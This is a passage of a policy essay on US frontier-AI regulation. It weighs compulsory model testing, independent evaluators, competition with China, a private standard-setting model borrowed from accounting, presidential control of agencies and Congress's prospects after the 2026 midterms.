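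Regulatory capture is also at least as likely under the arrangements Sacks has preferred. In July he spoke well of Hassabis's plan for a body that the industry would mostly fund. The White House let three developers comment on its voluntary framework before refusing to show it to anyone else. An agency that had to publish its draft rules would at least let a startup or a hospital see what the large developers had asked for.

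### Slow rules and scarce testers

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He noted that AI models now wrote most of the code at the leading developers, though four years earlier they had struggled to write a single sensible line. If a regulator takes two years to finish a rule, the models it covers could be out of use by then.

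Recent experience supports him. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled, and warned that AI rules could run into the same problem.

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by putting the basic duty in the statute and letting the agency update the technical details. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, developers' duty to take part would not depend on a long rulemaking, but the secretary of energy could not change the computing threshold until Congress passed a joint resolution approving the change. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models would stay outside the programme until Congress acted. The restriction would, however, protect companies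 from an official who wanted to regulate too broadly.

A quick review is of little use if the regulator lacks the capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework that would require the Commerce Department's centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to carry out evaluations. The centre's current $10 million appropriation would not support much testing. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed agency could delay every new model for months.

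Amodei and the House would both bring in private testers to make up for the shortage. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already called for each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Licensed testers could pay better than the government and grow faster, but many of their staff would come from the same few companies and might hope to return. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there has to be AI expertise "not owned by AI companies". An agency would still need enough of its own specialists to notice when a licensed tester did a poor job.

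### The lead over China

Opponents of regulation argue that China would catch up while American companies waited for permission. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A 90-day wait would equal half of a six-month lead, and a 60-day wait would equal a sixth of a twelve-month lead. One wait would reduce the lead by less than this, because research would continue with older models. But each much stronger model would require another wait, and the delays could add up.

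Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with measures to slow China: strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a long dispute over China and open models between Amodei and Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips.

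Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make the stronger claim that slowing American companies would itself slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. This is probably right for developers that depend heavily on copying, but slowing American companies would do less to slow those that make their own discoveries. The argument also applies less to Chinese companies as they become more successful.

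Neither reply would satisfy somebody who thinks losing any ground to China is unacceptable. However, testing takes much less time than pacing, and an evaluation run alongside a developer's own preparations for release might not delay the model at all. The China objection is therefore strong against Sanders's open-ended pause, moderate against a repeated 90-day wait and weak against compulsory testing.

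### Gadinis's case for standards and auditors

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has a different objection. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies, so he thinks an AI regulator would just carry out the wishes of the White House. He thinks Thune's proposed office would do this under the name of oversight.

Gadinis would build on what companies already do. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thinks companies still need a written standard and independent auditors to check that each company follows it. He argues that good structure alone is not enough, because OpenAI's nonprofit board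 was meant to control its chief executive and failed as soon as it tried.

His model is how accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years they ran it themselves. The SEC would not recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that had paid for it. Its members left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sat on the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards, and the United States has a similar board of its own.

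This design protects the content of the rules well. If a President fired every SEC commissioner, that alone would not change any accounting standard. A private board that decided how to test models for hacking abilities could have the same protection, so a developer that had quarrelled with the White House would face the same test as its rivals.

But the accounting system depends on government at nearly every step. The London club reformed because a regulator refused to accept its work. Companies follow the standards because securities law requires it, and the SEC can punish those that don't. Even so, auditors who were paid by their clients missed or tolerated the fraud at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year by creating a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect auditors.

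Gadinis also argues that the European Union's AI Act copied the systems companies had already built. If so, the Act added regulators and fines to those systems. His plan needs similar enforcement. Customers, insurers and investors might insist on an audit, but a developer with enough money and eager customers could refuse.

States could make a private standard mandatory. California, for example, could require every large developer to pass an audit against one, and a state attorney general does not answer to the President. Gadinis notes that California had begun registering inspectors the week before he wrote. This approach would combine his independent standard with a legal penalty, but a federal law overriding state rules on AI development would block it. The House draft would override those rules for three years, and the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws.

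### What a statute keeps when the President can fire the head

*Slaughter* affects the three main plans less than Gadinis suggests, because none of their sponsors was relying on an independent commission. A President could already dismiss the secretaries of energy and commerce at will, and would expect to be able to dismiss the head of any new cabinet department.

The statute would bind even a President who controlled the official. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the White House could not exempt a favoured company from the computing threshold or reduce the daily fine below $1 million. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan every year, and legislators would have to revisit the programme because of its seven-year limit. If officials blocked a model under the Senate plan, a judge could ask for their evidence. Anthropic had no comparable hearing in June, when Lutnick relied on an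 export law that Congress had largely exempted from court review.

These checks are more effective against a regulator that does too much than against one that does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case, death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court ruled that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A President who opposed AI regulation could therefore tell the agency to ignore violations of even a strong statute.

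Congress can reduce this risk by letting others enforce the same duties. It could authorise state attorneys general to sue, as several federal consumer laws do, or let injured people sue. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Although these lawsuits come too late to stop a dangerous release, a President has no power to drop them.

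### Prospects after the midterms

Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the Senate talks had been the most likely route to a law in 2026, but she also reported disputes over how far to go. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little sign of consensus. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. Any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

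Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027. Chuck Schumer's spokesperson said that Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda. The committee's senior Democrat, who is in line to replace Cruz, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October.

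The new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President's agreement, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both. Anthropic could decline to answer Casar's questions in August, but it would find them much harder to avoid if a committee asked them.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill creating a regulator could also face a veto from Trump, who has said that a strong president is the only guardrail AI requires. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Cohen told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction. Thune said the threats were real, and he also told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes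 Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that the President was "not really dug in" against guardrails for AI.

The administration has wanted Congress to override state AI rules since at least December 2025, so Democrats could offer limited preemption in return for compulsory testing. The coalition behind the September letter, which asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, would object. Anthropic accepted "surgical" preemption in June, but by November Amodei also wanted a federal minimum.

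Legislators were considering adding stricter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill and were seeking Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported on December 3. Stricter controls would meet one of Amodei's conditions for slowing down safely, but they would not require American developers to submit their models to anyone.
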